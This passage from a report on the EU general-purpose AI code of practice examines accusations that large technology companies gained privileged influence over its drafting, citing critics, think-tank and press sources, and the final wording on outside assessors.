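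Nemitz and Oueslati blamed the Commission's wish for signatures. Officials had come to judge the code's success by how many large companies signed, so each company could demand changes by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February that it wouldn't sign, months before there was a final text. Nemitz and Oueslati took this as proof that some refusals had little to do with the code's contents.

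They urged the Commission not to give in. They noted that the companies would have to obey the AI Act whether or not they signed the code, and that the Commission could give it general validity without their consent. The EU has since abolished that power.

The accusation is plausible but poorly documented. Nemitz had spent years in the Commission and may have had good sources, but he and Oueslati gave no dates for the meetings and didn't explain how they knew about the exclusive access. Oueslati was also an interested party, since he had campaigned for a measure the companies opposed. None of the three think tanks is known to have made the same accusation. In a brief for interface published less than three weeks later, Soder praised the process and didn't mention the accusation.

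Others shared the concern. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that some civil society groups accused the AI Office and the code's drafters of favouring American technology companies. Other groups praised the process as inclusive but said its speed and technical difficulty made it hard to take part. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, companies mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to the companies.

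It is unconfirmed whether the Commission ever answered the accusation directly. In March 2025 it had publicly announced separate workshops for model providers, and said that the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. But a workshop open to all providers is different from private meetings with a few of them, and the announcement didn't mention showing anyone a later draft.

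When the drafting was over, the AI Office said that more than 1,400 stakeholders had been involved, with 18 working group meetings and plenary sessions. Many people therefore had a chance to comment, but these figures don't show whether a few companies had a better chance than others.

The final wording on outside assessors gives mixed evidence of the companies' influence. The companies had wanted outside assessment to be optional, but the chairs kept it as a requirement and lengthened the suggested search for assessors. They also limited it to tests of the model and made the exemption for similar models easier to use. The chairs made these changes after the March draft, when other participants had no newer public text to comment on. The two concessions could have come from private meetings with the companies, from written comments sent in March, or from the chairs' own decision to simplify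 the text.
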